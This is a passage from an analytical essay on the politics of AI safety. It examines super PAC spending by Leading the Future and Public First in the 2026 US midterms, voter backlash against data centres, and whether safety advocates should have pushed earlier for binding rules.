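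Public First started some months later to oppose it. Its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that the money does not go to elections. By Public First's own figures, it outspent its rival.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light federal rulebook in place of state laws | Stricter safeguards |
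| Midterm spending | At least $54m | More than $63m |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected, by the count soon after the vote | 41 | 10 |
| Primary of Alex Bores in New York | $8m against him | $15m for him |

The totals come from NDTV Profit and are hard to compare with Stan's figure of $79 million for all AI super PACs, which covers spending on 68 seats in Congress and probably leaves out some money that the groups include in their own totals. By any of these figures, the two sides spent several times the American testing centre's annual budget of about $10 million arguing over who should regulate AI.

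Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its success rate of 85 per cent, compared with Public First's 59 per cent, is little evidence of its influence. If each of its 48 candidates had already had a 90 per cent chance of winning, about 43 would have won without its help. Sledge found that by late October the two networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. He attributes their caution to growing public anger about AI, though UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives Leading the Future's own explanation, that spending in primaries does more to shape how candidates think about AI.

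When supporters of the industry did take a large risk in the general election, they lost. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her.

The fight over Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was the clearest attempt to punish a legislator for an AI safety law. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his primary by Sledge's count, more than two-fifths of their total spending on primaries. Bores lost in June even though his supporters had spent nearly twice as much as his opponents. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give the industry a nominee who shared its views. The fight also hurt the industry's fundraising. OpenAI's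 employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million, according to NDTV Profit, and the network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

The safety campaign probably influenced whom the industry attacked, since the author of a frontier safety law was the biggest target, but the opposition would probably have formed without it. Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry had set up to punish its critics and reward its friends. Fairshake spent $166 million in the 2026 elections, about three times as much as Leading the Future, even though cryptocurrency faced no comparable campaign about extinction risk. An industry with a lot of money at stake will usually organise against costly rules. Safety advocates could have delayed this opposition by asking for less, but any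 meaningful request would eventually have provoked it.

In the states, opponents have weakened more safety laws than they have stopped. They may do better in the next Congress than the election results suggest, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election. An industry with allies in both parties can delay a bill or obtain exemptions without winning any public argument. However, campaign spending does not always secure a politician's support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who ended up favouring state AI rules that its donors oppose.

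### What voters were worried about

In early 2025 Leicht said that AI safety policy polled well but did not win votes. Most people said they supported safety rules when asked, but they hardly mentioned AI, or the dangers safety advocates associate with it, when asked which issues mattered most to them. He concluded that a politician gained little by prioritizing the subject.

AI had become far more prominent by November 2026, though how prominent depends on the question asked. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In another exit-poll result, reported in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56 per cent of voters called "AI and data centers" crucial or a major factor in their decision. But just before the election, HR NEWS (2026) noted in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that voters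 still did not rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes.

These findings are compatible because a voter can call half a dozen issues a major factor but can name only two or three as the most important. The 56 per cent figure also combines two subjects, so somebody who objects to a data centre's effect on the local electricity bill would give the same answer as somebody who fears a pandemic made with AI. Neither exit-poll figure shows how many people voted because of catastrophic risk, and the number is probably small. That April, *Have we already lost?* had observed that Americans were very sceptical of AI, but that their reasons were its power use and its threat to jobs.

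The ballot measures are better evidence of public opinion on data centres than any poll, because voters were answering one question. The industry lost 40 of 41 votes, Stan reports, while NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict construction. Democrats used the issue widely. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas and Sherrod Brown a Senate seat in Ohio, both major sites of data-centre construction, after appealing to unease about the buildings. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, agrees that anger over data centres helped the Democrats.

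It is hard to say how much it helped. Democrats also did well for reasons unrelated to AI. The opposition party often does well in midterms, and Miller and colleagues mention strong national headwinds against the Republicans. Hinojosa and Brown might have won anyway. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races lost, including some backed by Public First, which suggests that voters cared more about party than about a candidate's position on AI rules.

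Catastrophic risk had a smaller place in the campaign. Rutinel made his work on state AI laws central to his bid. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's bills, won his race with the help of $3 million that Public First gave to a committee supporting him. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned human extinction in his victory speech, but did so to attack technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning about their own products. Andrews had a wide-ranging technology programme in South Carolina, from which Miller and colleagues single out protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools.

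Leicht saw "notably little hope" that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026 or 2028. By AI safety he meant preventing catastrophe, and he was mostly right about the 2026 campaign. A few candidates stressed the subject, but the party as a whole talked about electricity, jobs and billionaires. He was wrong about 2026 if AI safety means regulating AI in general, because dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry, and some arrived in Washington with detailed proposals.

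The new majority could still act on catastrophic risk, since legislators often do things they did not campaign on. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that Democrats must protect people's "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", which could describe the aim of almost any AI bill. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser quoted in the report NDTV Profit carried, expected members of Congress to fear angry voters more than the industry's money. That fear should make safety rules easier to pass, even if most of the voters had other concerns in mind.

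Relying on public anger about data centres is risky. Leicht had warned safety advocates against joining environmentalists to oppose data centres, because the alliance would bring quick victories but make lasting enemies. The election makes his political calculation look too pessimistic, but a legislator can still satisfy voters who dislike data centres by making companies pay for their own electricity. That would be a reasonable law, but it would not stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen. If Congress passed it and moved on, safety advocates would have helped use up public anger on a different problem.

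### What the facts rule out

Several of the stronger claims have proved wrong. Cowen was wrong that the movement was dead. In the two and a half years after he wrote, three states passed frontier safety laws and Congress began to discuss emergency powers over models. Campaigners are wrong that industry will never let a moderate safety law pass, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act both passed, although moderating them removed most of their force. The claim that nothing from the elite phase lasted is also wrong, because the testing institutes survived changes of government in Britain and the United States.

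Leicht's claim about credibility fits 2025 much better than 2026. Officials in Washington turned against the language of safety, and its association with Biden seems to have contributed more to this than failed predictions did. Yet when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the same administration took the warning about cyber-attacks seriously enough to consider licensing. Earlier alarms had not stopped officials from taking a concrete one seriously. They responded mainly to cyber abilities that testers could demonstrate, which supports Leicht's view that people regulate a danger more readily once they can see it.

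There is less evidence about what a bolder campaign would have achieved. Nobody built a mass movement in 2023, so nobody knows whether one would have won a stronger law or only frightened off Sunak. The backlash of 2026 shows that many Americans could become angry about AI, but it took three more years of AI development, a great deal of construction and a series of hacks to anger them. A campaigner in 2023 could not have pointed to any of this.

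The rest of the disagreement depends on how much time people thought they had. Suppose that advocates can push for binding rules now or wait for a later opening, when the danger is easier to see. Pushing now succeeds with some probability *a*. It also annoys people, and so lowers the chance of getting good rules later by *d*. Let *t* be the probability that the danger arrives before the later opening. If we ignore the possibility that an early rule also helps later, pushing now is the better choice when:

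t × a > (1 − t) × d

With invented figures of 10 per cent for *a* and 20 per cent for *d*, pushing early is worthwhile only if *t* is above two-thirds, so advocates would have to be fairly sure that disaster was close. If the damage to later chances (*d*) is only 5 per cent, the threshold falls to one-third.

Events since 2024 suggest that *d* was lower than Leicht feared. By late 2026 Congress was considering stronger measures than any it had considered in 2023, and its drafters could copy from the early state laws. But *a* was also low, since the 2023 push for binding federal rules produced only a reporting requirement, which Trump cancelled. The case for an early push may therefore have been weak even if the push did little harm.

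Leicht accepts most of this reasoning. He wrote in 2024 that his argument weakens if AI becomes dangerous in a sudden jump, without smaller accidents to warn people first. He thought that anyone who believed 2023 was the only chance would have been wrong to hold back. People still disagree widely about AI timelines. *Have we already lost?* does not rule out nearly full automation of programming by 2028, whereas Landau-Taylor thinks that nobody has good grounds for any date. People could therefore agree on every event since 2023 and still disagree about whether advocates should have asked for more.
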